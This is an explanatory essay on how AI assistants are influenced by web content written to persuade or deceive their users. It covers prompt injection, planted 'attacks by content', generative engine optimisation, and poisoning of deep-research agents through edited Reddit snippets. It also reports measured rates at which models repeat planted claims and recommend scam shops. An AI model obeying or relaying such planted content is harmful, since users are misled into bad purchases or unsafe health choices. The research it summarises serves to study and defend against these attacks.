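# Whose interests an AI assistant serves when the content it reads tries to influence its user

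## What happens when an assistant reads text written to influence its user?

An AI assistant is a system, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for its user. Early assistants talked with one person and relied on what the model had learned in training. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* explains that a conversation may now draw on many sources, including the internet. Assistants search the web, open emails and compare shop listings, and much of what they read is written to persuade. People used to read such text themselves. Increasingly, an assistant reads it first and the user sees only the assistant's account of it. That account may leave out the attempt to persuade, or it may repeat the attempt to a user who trusts the assistant more than the original text.

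In an invented case, a user with knee pain asks an assistant whether to buy a particular joint supplement. The assistant finds five pages: a hospital's advice on sore knees, a summary of clinical trials, a pharmacy's price list, a forum thread, and an article that looks like an independent review. The supplement's manufacturer paid for the article but does not disclose the payment. According to the article, nine in ten buyers walked without pain within two weeks, and readers should act now because a damaged joint "will not wait". Nothing in the other four pages supports the figure.

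### From the question to the answer

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as "user", "assistant" or "tool" that marks its source. To get a web page, the model writes a message to a tool such as a browser, and the tool's response is added to the list as a new message. The model then runs again on the longer list, and may call more tools before it writes the message that ends its turn. The disguised advertisement is therefore in the same input as the user's question, with a role label to tell the two apart.

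The model first turns the question into one or more search queries. Web page authors don't influence the first query, but the model runs again after every page, and its later queries can include terms it has just read. If an article names a patented ingredient or a "landmark study", the model may search for that term and find pages that the article's author may also have written.

People who write text to influence an assistant's user have the most opportunity when the assistant searches. Assistants look up sources on the live internet before they answer, a method engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Miller (2026) points out in *AI Manipulation* that whoever controls what they retrieve gains influence over the answer without changing the model. Companies now sell generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web content so that AI assistants will cite or recommend it.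 Miller counts more than 50 of these companies and puts the market at $1.01 billion in 2025, with a projection of over $17 billion by 2034. The practice is not dishonest in itself, since a hospital that wants assistants to find its advice on knees can hire the same consultants as a supplement manufacturer.

The assistant has to choose which search results to open and how far to rely on each, and authors can fake the signs of reliability. Miller and colleagues at Demos, a British think tank, audited the web pages of a Russian influence operation under international sanctions. The text had many statistics, little hedging and fabricated chains of attribution, all of which Miller says models mistake for authority. About 98% of the pages also let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, but this is weak evidence of intent because any publisher who wants search traffic has reason to allow the same.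 The operation also made one source look like many by spreading its material across a self-reinforcing network of sites, which is stronger evidence of intent.

Repetition of this kind can defeat some technical protections. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) discusses a defence that preserves the information in honest pages as long as planted pages do not fill every slot in the results, but the model may still write its answer from the planted pages. If one of five pages is an advertisement, the honest sources outnumber it four to one, but a manufacturer with four websites would reverse that ratio.

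When the model reads a page, it can take in text that a human visitor would never notice, such as the commands in invisible lettering that Fortune (2025) describes. Other text written for machines is visible to people too. Schlichtkrull uses the word "botbait" for disinformation made to fool AI agents, and cites fake marketplace listings that warn human shoppers away so that only automated buyers fall for them.

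The assistant then writes its answer by picking a few claims out of the five pages and rewording them, with or without naming their sources. The author cannot control this step but can make some sentences easier to pick up than others. For example, "nine in ten walked without pain" fits into a short answer more readily than a paragraph on the limits of small trials. The user may see only the answer, since OpenAI notes that users typically see their own messages and the assistant's replies, and messages from tools only in some cases. So the user may never see the advertisement or the cues that might have made a human reader suspicious, such as the layout or a button leading to the shop.

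Some assistants also keep notes from one conversation to the next. If the assistant in the example stores "this supplement relieves knee pain" as a fact, the claim can affect an answer months later, when nobody remembers the page it came from. Schlichtkrull expects authors to target these notes because advertisers and propagandists already spend so much on planting memories in people. This prediction rests on an analogy with people, and Schlichtkrull's experiment did not test it.

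### Who may give the assistant instructions

Four parties have a stake in the assistant's answer. The maker, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and sets its basic rules. The operator, which OpenAI calls the "developer", is a business that builds a product on the model, such as a pharmacy chain with a health app. The user asks the question. The author wrote or paid for the page the assistant retrieved.

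Of the parties involved, only the text's author has no right to direct the assistant. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to think and behave, names the maker, operators and users as "principals", meaning the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. It classes search results and documents as "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instruction inside them as information. OpenAI likewise gives tool messages and quoted text no authority by default. The company revised its Model Spec in October 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy of authority "fundamentally unchanged". He also noted that OpenAI's short list of sources of risk now includes manipulation by third parties.

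A party's authority to instruct an assistant depends on its role in the conversation. A supplement manufacturer that builds a shopping assistant for its own website is an operator, and may tell the model to discuss only its products. The manufacturer has no authority to instruct somebody else's assistant that reads a web page it wrote.

### Commands, false claims and relayed persuasion

The disguised advertisement could influence the answer in three ways. The crudest is a line that orders any AI reading it to recommend the product. This is prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as instructions in external content meant to make the model do something the user did not ask for.

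The article could also misinform the assistant without containing any instructions, as the nine-in-ten figure does. Schlichtkrull, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, coined the term "attack by content" for cases where an author leaves biased, misleading or false information for an agent to find and the agent adopts it.

Finally, the article could try to influence the user through the assistant. The warning that a joint "will not wait" contains no order and almost no fact to adopt, but it puts pressure on a worried reader, and it still does if the assistant repeats the urgency in its answer. Schlichtkrull notes that an attacker may want to convince the user and "recruit" the agent to do the convincing. Google DeepMind researchers put attacks on the person behind the agent in a separate class, which they call largely unexplored, according to The Decoder's summary. Influence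 that still reaches the user after the assistant has processed a page can be called pass-through persuasion.

An assistant that never obeyed a web page would still repeat the false figure and could still pass on the alarm. Schlichtkrull shows why with two versions of an offer from a website that sells airline tickets for £100. The seller tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper in the first version, and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days in the second. A filter that looks for instructions can catch the first, but the second contains only information. Whether the refund offer is an excellent deal or a fraud depends on whether the seller is lying, which the agent can't tell from the wording. People judging honesty from a message alone do about as well as chance, and language models can write falsehoods in the style of truth. Schlichtkrull concludes that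 the agent has to look beyond the page for other evidence on the claim and information about the source.

The makers' rule about instructions has the same limit, because treating everything on a page as information does not protect a model from bad information. Anthropic deals with that separately by asking Claude to use good judgment and be sceptical of unreliable websites, which is much vaguer than "do not obey". The assistant also can't protect its user by letting nothing it reads affect it. Schlichtkrull calls persuadability "a feature, not a bug". The assistant searched in order to learn something, and the summary of clinical trials should change its answer.

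Even the problem of commands remains unsolved. In December 2025, Fortune reported OpenAI's view that nobody is likely ever to fully "solve" prompt injection, any more than scams on the web. By March 2026, OpenAI had observed that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, or tricking people into cooperating. A command inside a plausible story is hard to separate from a false claim, so progress on one problem probably depends partly on progress on the other.

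### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

The trial summary and the advertisement may both change what the user believes, but only one of them is objectionable. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) provides definitions that distinguish them. It uses "persuasion" as an umbrella term for influence on a belief or action that a person could at least in theory resist, which excludes coercion by threats. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgment by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

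Deception means causing a false belief on purpose, and El-Sayed and colleagues classify it as a special case of manipulation. The nine-in-ten figure is deception if the manufacturer knows it is false. "Will not wait" can manipulate without deceiving, because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and the line exploits that tendency.

Intention makes these definitions hard to apply when an assistant stands between the author and the reader. El-Sayed and colleagues quote one account that defines manipulation as both intentional and covert, but their own definition of manipulative AI output requires neither. It depends on how the output is likely to affect the reader. By that test, an assistant that repeats the nine-in-ten figure in good faith may have produced a manipulative answer, even though only the manufacturer deceived anyone. The test may be too broad, since some honest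 mistakes would also meet it, but a bad purchase costs the user the same whatever anyone intended.

Many messages mix good reasons with manipulation, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who gives a client scientific evidence of the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Both push the client toward the same decision, which may well be a good one. The shaming can also be done openly, which is a problem for definitions of manipulation that require it to be covert. An assistant summarising the coach's web page could keep the evidence and leave out the shaming.

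Selective evidence is harder to handle. Suppose the supplement article cited three genuine trials with good results and omitted five with poor ones. Every sentence in it would be true and relevant. El-Sayed and colleagues say that rational persuasion can do harm when information is missing, as when someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy. Schlichtkrull counts omitting details among the attacker's methods. It matters whether somebody left the facts out deliberately, but an assistant that has only the page often cannot tell.

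### Four answers to the user with knee pain

The assistant in the example has at least four ways to handle the article's main claim.

- It can repeat the claim: "Yes, it looks worth buying. Nine in ten people walk without pain within two weeks."
- It can attribute the claim: "According to one online review, nine in ten buyers walked without pain within two weeks."
- It can leave the claim out, and answer from the hospital's advice and the trial summary alone.
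- It can flag the source: "One page presents itself as an independent review but appears to be advertising for the supplement. It claims that nine in ten buyers lost their pain, and I found nothing to support that."

If the assistant repeats the claim, it presents the manufacturer's advertisement as its own advice. Attributing the claim to "one online review" looks more careful and is accurate, but it still hides that the manufacturer paid for the review. The user doesn't learn that the source has an interest in the sale.

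Leaving the claim out keeps the advertisement from influencing the user's decision, but the user does not learn that the assistant discarded something. They cannot object if it discarded the wrong page, and they will be no better prepared if they see the same article elsewhere. Flagging the claim gives the user the most information, but it is also the hardest option for the assistant, which has to recognise the advertisement and risks wrongly accusing an honest reviewer.

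These differences make failures harder to count. Schlichtkrull asked 19 models whether a document should go into a summary for the user, and every model said yes to more than half of the planted documents. A model that said yes might then have repeated the claim, attributed it or flagged it, and those summaries would leave the user with very different beliefs about the supplement.

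## What does an assistant owe its user, and what does it owe the author of a page?

Which of the four answers the user with knee pain should get depends on what the assistant owes that user and what it owes the article's author. The law has long had rules for people in a similar position. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person and under that person's control, as a lawyer does for a client. Agents are fiduciaries, people bound to act for another's benefit. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) also counts doctors, investment advisers, company officers and parents as fiduciaries. All of them know things that the people who depend on them do not. A patient usually can't tell a necessary operation from one that is merely profitable, so an unscrupulous doctor could take advantage.

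### Applying a fiduciary's duties to the disguised advertisement

The central duty is loyalty, which Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, defines as a duty to act in the beneficiary's interests and not to put one's own interests, or a third party's, above them. It would be disloyal for the assistant's maker to take money from a third party such as the supplement manufacturer and have the assistant recommend the supplement in return. In the knee-pain example, nobody has paid the maker, and an assistant that repeats the nine-in-ten figure has only been fooled by it. When a seller fools a human agent acting for a buyer, the agent's fault is usually carelessness rather than disloyalty, and the same is probably true of most failures with retrieved content.

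The duty of care requires competent and informed judgment, and Lange stresses that it includes a duty to find things out. A fiduciary who could have learned something relevant and did not is in breach even if the decision turns out well. By this standard, an assistant that repeated the nine-in-ten figure without looking for support would have failed the user even if the figure later proved true. A careful assistant would read the trial summary, check who published the article and search for the claim elsewhere. How much checking is enough depends on the stakes. A user who takes blood-thinning drugs has more to lose from a badly chosen supplement than one who risks only wasting £20.

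Fiduciaries must also disclose conflicts of interest. Erickson gives the example of a doctor who must mention any financial stake in a drug's success when suggesting that a patient join a trial of it. Strictly, this duty covers the adviser's own conflicts, such as a deal between the assistant's maker and the manufacturer, so it would not cover the manufacturer's secret payment for the article. Lange describes a broader duty of candour, which covers material facts that beneficiaries need to know to protect their interests, and arguably this includes the payment. If the assistant had good reason to think that the article was advertising, attributing the figure to "one online review" would fall short of candour.

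An assistant can give away a user's private information while looking things up for them. Erickson argues that an assistant should not pass a user's information to third parties without explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances such as a criminal investigation. Suppose the supplement's website offers a "personal joint score" to visitors who enter their age, weight and medicines. The assistant may know these from earlier conversations. If it filled in the form to get a better answer, it would give the user's medical details to a company that is trying to sell the user a supplement.

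Lange adds a duty of good faith, which limits why a company may change a product that people have come to rely on. An update that made the assistant less sceptical of shop pages, just to increase sales, would violate this duty.

### Who would owe these duties

One objection to holding an assistant to a duty of loyalty is that it is not a legal person. It can't pay damages, and no professional body can strike it off a register. Erickson discusses a version of this objection, that an assistant is a tool and nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. Erickson replies that a hammer does not simulate an adviser on every part of a person's life, and that the duty could in any case fall on the companies that design and deploy the assistant. The second reply is stronger because companies are legal persons and some, such as trust companies, are already fiduciaries.

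Lange places the duties on the "developer", meaning whichever company controls how the system behaves. If a maker and an operator share control, they also share the duties. These companies have discretion over matters central to their users' welfare. Users can't inspect the training or verify that the system works in their interests, and they come to rely on it as they share information and build a history with it.

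Lange does not think this is enough, since employers also have discretion over their employees' welfare without being their fiduciaries. Lange also requires an undertaking, stated or implied, to act in the other person's interest, and argues that companies give one by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for the user. Fiduciary law typically treats such undertakings as binding even if the contract disclaims them. The strength of the undertaking depends on the assistant's purpose, how much it invites people to disclose, and how long they are meant to use it.

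Erickson also starts from design, arguing that companies take on an adviser's responsibilities when they make software that behaves like a human adviser. Under either argument, someone who has discussed their arthritis with the same assistant for months has a good claim. The claim is much weaker for someone who types the knee question into a search engine and reads the AI summary at the top, because there is no relationship and hardly any personality. Yet the disguised advertisement could mislead both users in the same way. For one-off questions, an ordinary duty not to give careless advice may be a better basis for a claim than fiduciary law.

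Lange's argument also has to be extended to cover retrieved content. The four risks Lange analyses all come from the company's choices, such as training for engagement or changing the product without notice, whereas a stranger wrote the supplement article. But the company still controls how the assistant searches, which signs of reliability it is trained to rely on and whether it mentions its doubts, and this is the kind of control the argument requires.

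It is less clear whether anyone could enforce such duties. Erickson answers that law firms and medical practices could also have called a duty of care infeasible, yet they manage to meet one. The comparison is not fully convincing, because a doctor sees a few dozen patients a day, while an assistant may serve hundreds of millions of people. Lange acknowledges earlier criticism of proposals to treat digital platforms in general as fiduciaries. Critics objected that the platforms' conflicts of interest are structural, that enforcement at scale is difficult, and that the label could pre-empt stronger measures. In response, Lange limits the claim to extended use of assistants and offers it as a complement to regulation.

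### The maker's own interests

A company that profits when people keep using its assistant has its own interest in every answer. Lange regards this as a breach of loyalty even when no user is harmed. Similarly, a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture they personally profit from does wrong even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgment free of that interest.

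Lange distinguishes three kinds of measure a company might train on. Feedback that tracks real benefit to users creates no conflict. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes a question of loyalty if the company knows the scores are misleading and leaves the problem alone because fixing it would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue are the clearest conflict. Satisfaction scores matter most in the supplement case. Users would rather read "Nine in ten walked without pain" than a summary of disappointing trials, so a company that trains on satisfaction could end up helping the supplement's manufacturer without ever having dealt with it.

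According to Lange, a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest where possible, and otherwise neutralise it so that it does not affect their judgment. If neither is possible, they must stop the activity. Lange's proposals aim to neutralise the conflict: separate teams for engagement and for design that affects users, independent review of training, records of why the company made each decision, and identifiable people who answer for it. Lange doubts that these will be enough with current methods, since engagement is closely tied to what companies optimise the model for. OpenAI bars its models from pursuing revenue for the company as a goal, but on Lange's view the company would still have its own interest and control the training, so the conflict would remain.

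### What OpenAI's rules cover

Assistants currently have no fiduciary duty to their users, as Erickson notes, so users depend largely on the rules that developers set for themselves. OpenAI's latest Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, operators direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

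Since the chain of command is essentially the same as before, the version of October 2025 still gives a good picture of how it works. OpenAI assigns every instruction one of these levels, from highest to lowest:

- Root: fixed rules that come only from the Spec and that nobody can override.
- System: rules from OpenAI that can vary with the product or with the user's age.
- Developer: instructions from the operator.
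- User: instructions from the person using the product.
- Guideline: defaults that context alone can override.
- No authority: tool outputs, the assistant's own messages, and quoted or untrusted text.

Retrieved pages rank lowest in authority, though people who rank higher can lend them some. For example, a programmer who asks for a new feature normally wants the assistant to follow the project's instruction files. OpenAI tells the model to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about those that might be intended but could have serious side effects. In other cases, the model should make its best guess and "loudly call out" the uncertainty.

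The Spec's worked examples apply these rules to suspicious content. In one, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The last line of the pasted text is an instruction to search the user's email for sensitive numbers. The model should write the summary and ask whether the user meant that instruction. In another, a user tells the model to follow the security updates on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the updates to weaken the company's security. The model should describe what looks wrong and wait for confirmation.

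In a third example, about a tax credit, the assistant finds a page that recommends an "instant" eligibility check, which would put the user's social security number and income into a web address. The assistant should keep looking and direct the user to official resources. The check is similar to the "personal joint score" on the supplement website, and the rule protects the user's confidentiality even if the page's author only wanted customers.

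Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The rules are therefore evidence of what OpenAI is aiming for, but not necessarily of how its assistants behave.

### When a page only persuades

The pages in these examples all ask for something to be done, but the supplement article doesn't need to ask the assistant for anything. Under the rule, the assistant must treat the nine-in-ten figure as information, which leaves open whether to believe it. OpenAI's statement that "a random web page should not be trusted at all" is about instructions in tool outputs, not facts.

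A closer rule in the 2025 version is that content with less authority must not influence how the model interprets principles with more authority, whether by a command, a moral appeal or a logical argument. The assistant therefore must not reinterpret its rules because of an argument on a web page, but the page may still change its view of another subject, such as knees.

OpenAI also compares the model to a conscientious employee who reports to the user or the operator. Such an employee may politely push back when a request runs against the user's best interests, but respects the user's final decision. The comparison is about requests from the boss, but it extends naturally to material from outsiders. An employee who came back from a trade fair and presented a brochure's sales figures as their own research would be doing a bad job, even if they hadn't followed any instructions from the exhibitor.

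The 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds a section on using context, which includes tool results. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes one of its examples, an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks the user first when the bank details have changed. New bank details are a claim rather than a command, so this example covers content that may be false. But the agent asks because the action is costly or the situation is unclear. The assistant that answers the knee question takes no costly action itself, since it only gives advice and the user spends the money.

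OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A persuasive page that contains no instructions is one such situation. Good examples would help a model learn that judgment, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have "overdetermined answers" and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The older examples of web content have the same weakness. Few people would hesitate over a request for a social security number on a web page, but an article that cites three genuine trials and omits five would test a model's judgment.

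### When the operator and the user want different things

Operators outrank users in OpenAI's chain of command and may limit what the assistant says. In one example from the 2025 version, the operator of an assistant for a store called Acme tells it not to bring up other stores, not to disparage them if a customer asks, and to steer the conversation towards Acme's products. OpenAI approves of the assistant following these instructions. It gives operators so much latitude because, it argues, those who restrict users too heavily "will be less competitive in an open market".

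That argument works when users can see the restriction. Someone who asks a recipe app about sports and gets an offer of cooking tips knows to look elsewhere. But suppose a pharmacy chain sells the knee supplement and tells its assistant never to criticise products in stock. The assistant reads the disguised advertisement, finds no evidence for its claims, and leaves its doubts out of the answer. The user sees an ordinary recommendation and, not knowing that anything is missing, has no reason to switch to a competitor. OpenAI itself notes that users may not know about an operator's instructions and that their goals may differ from the operator's.

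OpenAI makes additional commitments for its own consumer products, including easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and transparency about the important rules behind the model's behaviour. It encourages operators to follow these commitments but doesn't require them to. A user who asks the same question about the supplement could therefore have weaker assurances in a pharmacy's app than in ChatGPT. Under Anthropic's constitution, operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them.

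Similarly, a shop assistant isn't a fiduciary, and most customers discount the advice because they know who pays the wages. An app with a pharmacy's name on it gives users the same clue, but one that a supplement manufacturer presents as an independent guide to joint health does not. Erickson would require disclosure wherever a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised by its ownership, financial interests or political incentives. Under that test, a platform that takes money from payday lenders would have to say so when a user asks about small-business loans. If a conflict is harmful enough, Erickson adds, the assistant may decline to answer and explain why.

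The test works well for the manufacturer's "independent" guide. It is less decisive for the pharmacy, because disclosing that a pharmacy sells supplements adds little to what users already know. They need to know that the pharmacy has told the assistant not to criticise its supplements, which isn't obvious.

### When loyalty turns into paternalism

An assistant with a duty to serve its user's best interests has to judge what those interests are, and the user may disagree. Erickson gives the example of a user who asks for tips on the best vape. A strict fiduciary might refuse, since vaping is likely to harm the user's health. Erickson thinks the assistant should provide the information, with a warning where appropriate, and refuse only egregious requests, such as requests for help with illegal acts. Where to draw the line depends on how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is acute or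 chronic, and whether it affects anyone else.

OpenAI's new Spec takes a similar position in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" would replace the person's judgment with its own. The model may raise facts or consequences that the user might care about on reflection, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* offers draft wording for such documents, in which the model is "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker".

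With retrieved content, paternalism is easy to miss because it need not involve a refusal. An assistant can silently drop the supplement article to protect the user. By OpenAI's standard, this is closer to deciding for the user than flagging the article would be. But five web pages contain hundreds of claims, and a user who asks for an answer doesn't want all of them. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to mention what it left out when knowing about it could change the user's decision. A user about to buy the supplement has reason to want to know that its glowing review looks like advertising, while one who asked how to treat a sore knee in general probably doesn't.

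Sometimes the user wants the sales pitch in an article. A rival company's marketing manager might ask for the article's most effective lines, and a loyal assistant would supply them without toning down their urgency. Passing on persuasion is harmful mainly when the assistant presents it as its own advice.

### What the author can claim

Authors have no right to the user's attention. The manufacturer cannot fairly complain if the assistant leaves out "will not wait", or prefers the trial summary to the article. But an answer can harm authors, who are people and organisations. According to Newsroom America, care in the new Spec includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. The 2025 version has a rule on respecting creators, but its examples concern intellectual property, where the model should not reproduce song lyrics or get round a newspaper's paywall. Elsewhere OpenAI lists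 sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person as one of the errors a model might make.

An author's most basic claim on an assistant is not to be misquoted. Suppose the hospital's page states that small trials suggest modest relief for some patients, and the assistant reports that the hospital recommends the supplement. This error harms the hospital's reputation and may leave the user's knee worse off. Accurate quotation usually serves both the author and the user, so it is the easiest duty to authors to defend.

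The interests of the user and the page's author conflict when the user would gain from a falsehood. Lawyers have a rule for this situation. Under Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a lawyer representing a client may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. The official comment adds that a lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer relevant facts to an opposing party, but that partly true but misleading statements can be misrepresentations.

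The rule also works well when an assistant writes to an author. If the user wants the trial data behind the nine-in-ten figure, the assistant can email the manufacturer and request it. It needn't reveal that the user has arthritis or is considering a rival product, and confidentiality is a reason not to. But it shouldn't pretend to write on behalf of a hospital, even if that would get a faster reply.

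The rule for lawyers fits less well when the assistant talks about an author to its user. It protects the people a lawyer speaks to and covers only statements the lawyer knows to be false. A language model can invent a quotation without anything that clearly counts as knowing it is false, and the quotation harms the author either way. The assistant therefore owes authors some duty of care as well as honesty, at least enough to check a quotation against the page.

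Accusations require the most care, because even a fairly accurate assistant could accuse many innocent people. Suppose that one page in ten is a disguised advertisement, and that the assistant flags 90% of these but also 5% of honest pages. Out of 1,000 pages, it would flag 90 advertisements and 45 honest pages, so a third of its flags would be wrong. An assistant may also repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks about the product, which could ruin a small business where one customer's suspicion would not.

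An assistant can more easily warn its user and treat an author fairly if it reports its evidence instead of a verdict. It can seldom know that an author lied or took money, but it can see that an article links only to the manufacturer's shop, names no reviewer and gives no source for its main figure. Telling the user "I found no evidence for the nine-in-ten claim, and the article links only to the manufacturer's shop" is about as good a warning as "this review is fake", and an honest reviewer could answer it by producing the source.

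## How often do assistants repeat what manipulative pages want them to say?

Published failure rates range from 4% to 98%, mostly because researchers have measured different things. Some give a model a planted document and ask what it would do with the document. Others also test whether a search would find the document. Still others ask commercial assistants everyday questions and check the answers for bad sources. An assistant that repeats 90% of the planted claims it reads may still do its users little harm if it rarely reads any.

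### When the planted page is already in front of the model

Schlichtkrull had 19 models decide whether planted documents belonged in a summary, with no search involved. The 60 documents were fictional, with ten in each of six areas such as finance, healthcare and charity. Schlichtkrull drafted them with Claude Opus 4 and edited them by hand. On average, the models included 88.6% of the documents. Claude Sonnet 4 included the fewest, at 61.7%, and three models included 98.3%.

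The documents influenced the assistants' answers even though they contained no instructions. Security tests for agents, such as the AgentDojo benchmark, focus on malicious instructions, so a model could pass these tests and still recommend a fake charity.

Models accepted 99.5% of the documents about fake charities and 98.2% of those about worthless products, but only 75% of the healthcare documents. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten healthcare documents and accepted nine of the ten about worthless products. The joint supplement in the knee-pain example would fit either category, so the same model might respond to the advertisement quite differently depending on whether it treated the user's question as a medical question or a shopping question.

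These figures probably overstate the problem. The models couldn't look anything up, and every document had been planted, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The rates fell sharply when Schlichtkrull added a sentence refuting the document or a critical note on its source.

Manipulated sources can get a flawed product recommended even when the model has alternatives to compare. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 600 recommendation cases and rewrote the sources that sellers control, using 22 variants of generative engine optimisation. Flawed products entered the recommendations up to 83.2 percentage points more often, though the typical increase was smaller. The test again skipped the search step and gave the model the rewritten sources directly.

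### When a search has to find the page first

Deep-research agents run many searches and write a long report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that searches on a topic keep returning the same few pages that anybody can edit or comment on, so drawing on many pages may not make these agents safer. User-written sites such as Reddit and YouTube supplied 17–23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set about comparing products.

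Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech put 176 questions on 11 topics to the agents STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Their software intercepted the search results and added a recommendation for an invented product or business to pages the search had returned, without changing the live web. When they added about 13 words to the short preview of one page, the invented product or business appeared in 22–37% of all reports, and in 38–51% of those where the search returned the altered page. In a report on Mexican food near Austin, Co-STORM called an invented restaurant "highly recommended" and cited a Reddit thread.

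In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads with a longer planted passage at the end. The fake appeared in 18–31% of the agents' reports across all runs, and in 30–53% when the search returned an altered page. Press coverage, including Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend*, gave the higher range, from text that made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved.

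| Agent | Planted text as a share of retrieved text | Runs where the search returned an altered page | Reports naming the fake, all runs | Reports naming the fake when the page was returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 0.6% | 35.7% | 18.8% | 52.5% |
| STORM | 0.5% | 75.6% | 30.7% | 40.6% |
| OmniThink | 3.9% | 61.7% | 18.3% | 29.7% |

The paper's abstract describes 30–53% as a citation rate after an attack on a whole Reddit forum. But in the detailed results, 30–53% is how often the fake's name appeared when three pages were altered for each topic.

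Success also depended on the topic. When the search returned the altered page preview, an invented roadside-assistance service got into 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency never got into more than 30%. Searches about weight-loss supplements hardly ever returned the same user-written page twice, perhaps because health authorities' websites dominate the results. Zhang and colleagues then asked Co-STORM 460 questions about substances with little or no authoritative evidence behind them. The search returned the planted text for 21.5% of these questions, and 10% of the reports named a compound that does not exist. Users may therefore be safer asking about a well-studied joint supplement than about an obscure one.

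All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current systems. Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant publishing false claims on the live web. Instead, they counted how often the agents' reports cited user-written pages. These pages received 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% of those in OpenAI's, so this kind of attack probably has fewer opportunities to influence OpenAI's product.

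### Which defences failed, and what they cost

Removing all user-written sites from the search results stopped this attack, but the agent also lost whatever honest people had posted there. Someone who wants to cancel a cable contract, for example, may learn more from other customers than from the company's website. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on Co-STORM, it used 10.2 pages per report instead of 12.5, because it did not search for replacements. Yet the reports' quality score, which another language model assigned, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues argue that the score is insensitive to the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, but it means their claim that the reports got worse rests more on argument than on measurement.

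A narrower defence would filter out only text that looks artificial. Such filters usually rely on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The planted passages were more fluent than the real comments, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would discard the real comments instead. Three detectors of this type scored between 0.62 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

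Another option is to have a language model inspect each retrieved text for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would increase model calls by 7–11% if it covered only user-written pages, and by 33–61% if it covered everything. A 10% increase might be worthwhile, but they don't say how many fakes the inspection would catch.

They also looked for traces of manipulation in the finished reports. Altered reports resembled the clean report on the same question (0.86–0.89 on a similarity scale) more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled one another (0.72–0.80), so the altered ones did not stand out. This comparison isn't quite fair, since two reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different questions. But an agent in normal use would have no clean report to compare with.

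### Fake shops in real answers

The best recent figures on what shoppers see come from Podqi, a company with an interest in the result. It sells software that finds copies and counterfeits of its clients' goods, gets them taken down and seeks compensation, according to the *Podqi* entry in Stanford Law School's directory of legal technology. In September 2026, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands and which regional websites the brands have. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, according to *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026), which summarises results first reported by The Verge.

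Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a brand, sold suspected counterfeits or was abandoned, since a fraudster might later take over the address. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, adds that any mention of a risky site counted, even when the assistant warned the user. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. Since about 9% of all 6,795 answers contained such a site, roughly one answer in twenty recommended one. ChatGPT gave warnings most often, in 24% of its answers with risky sites. In one of the worst cases, Perplexity called an unrelated website the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

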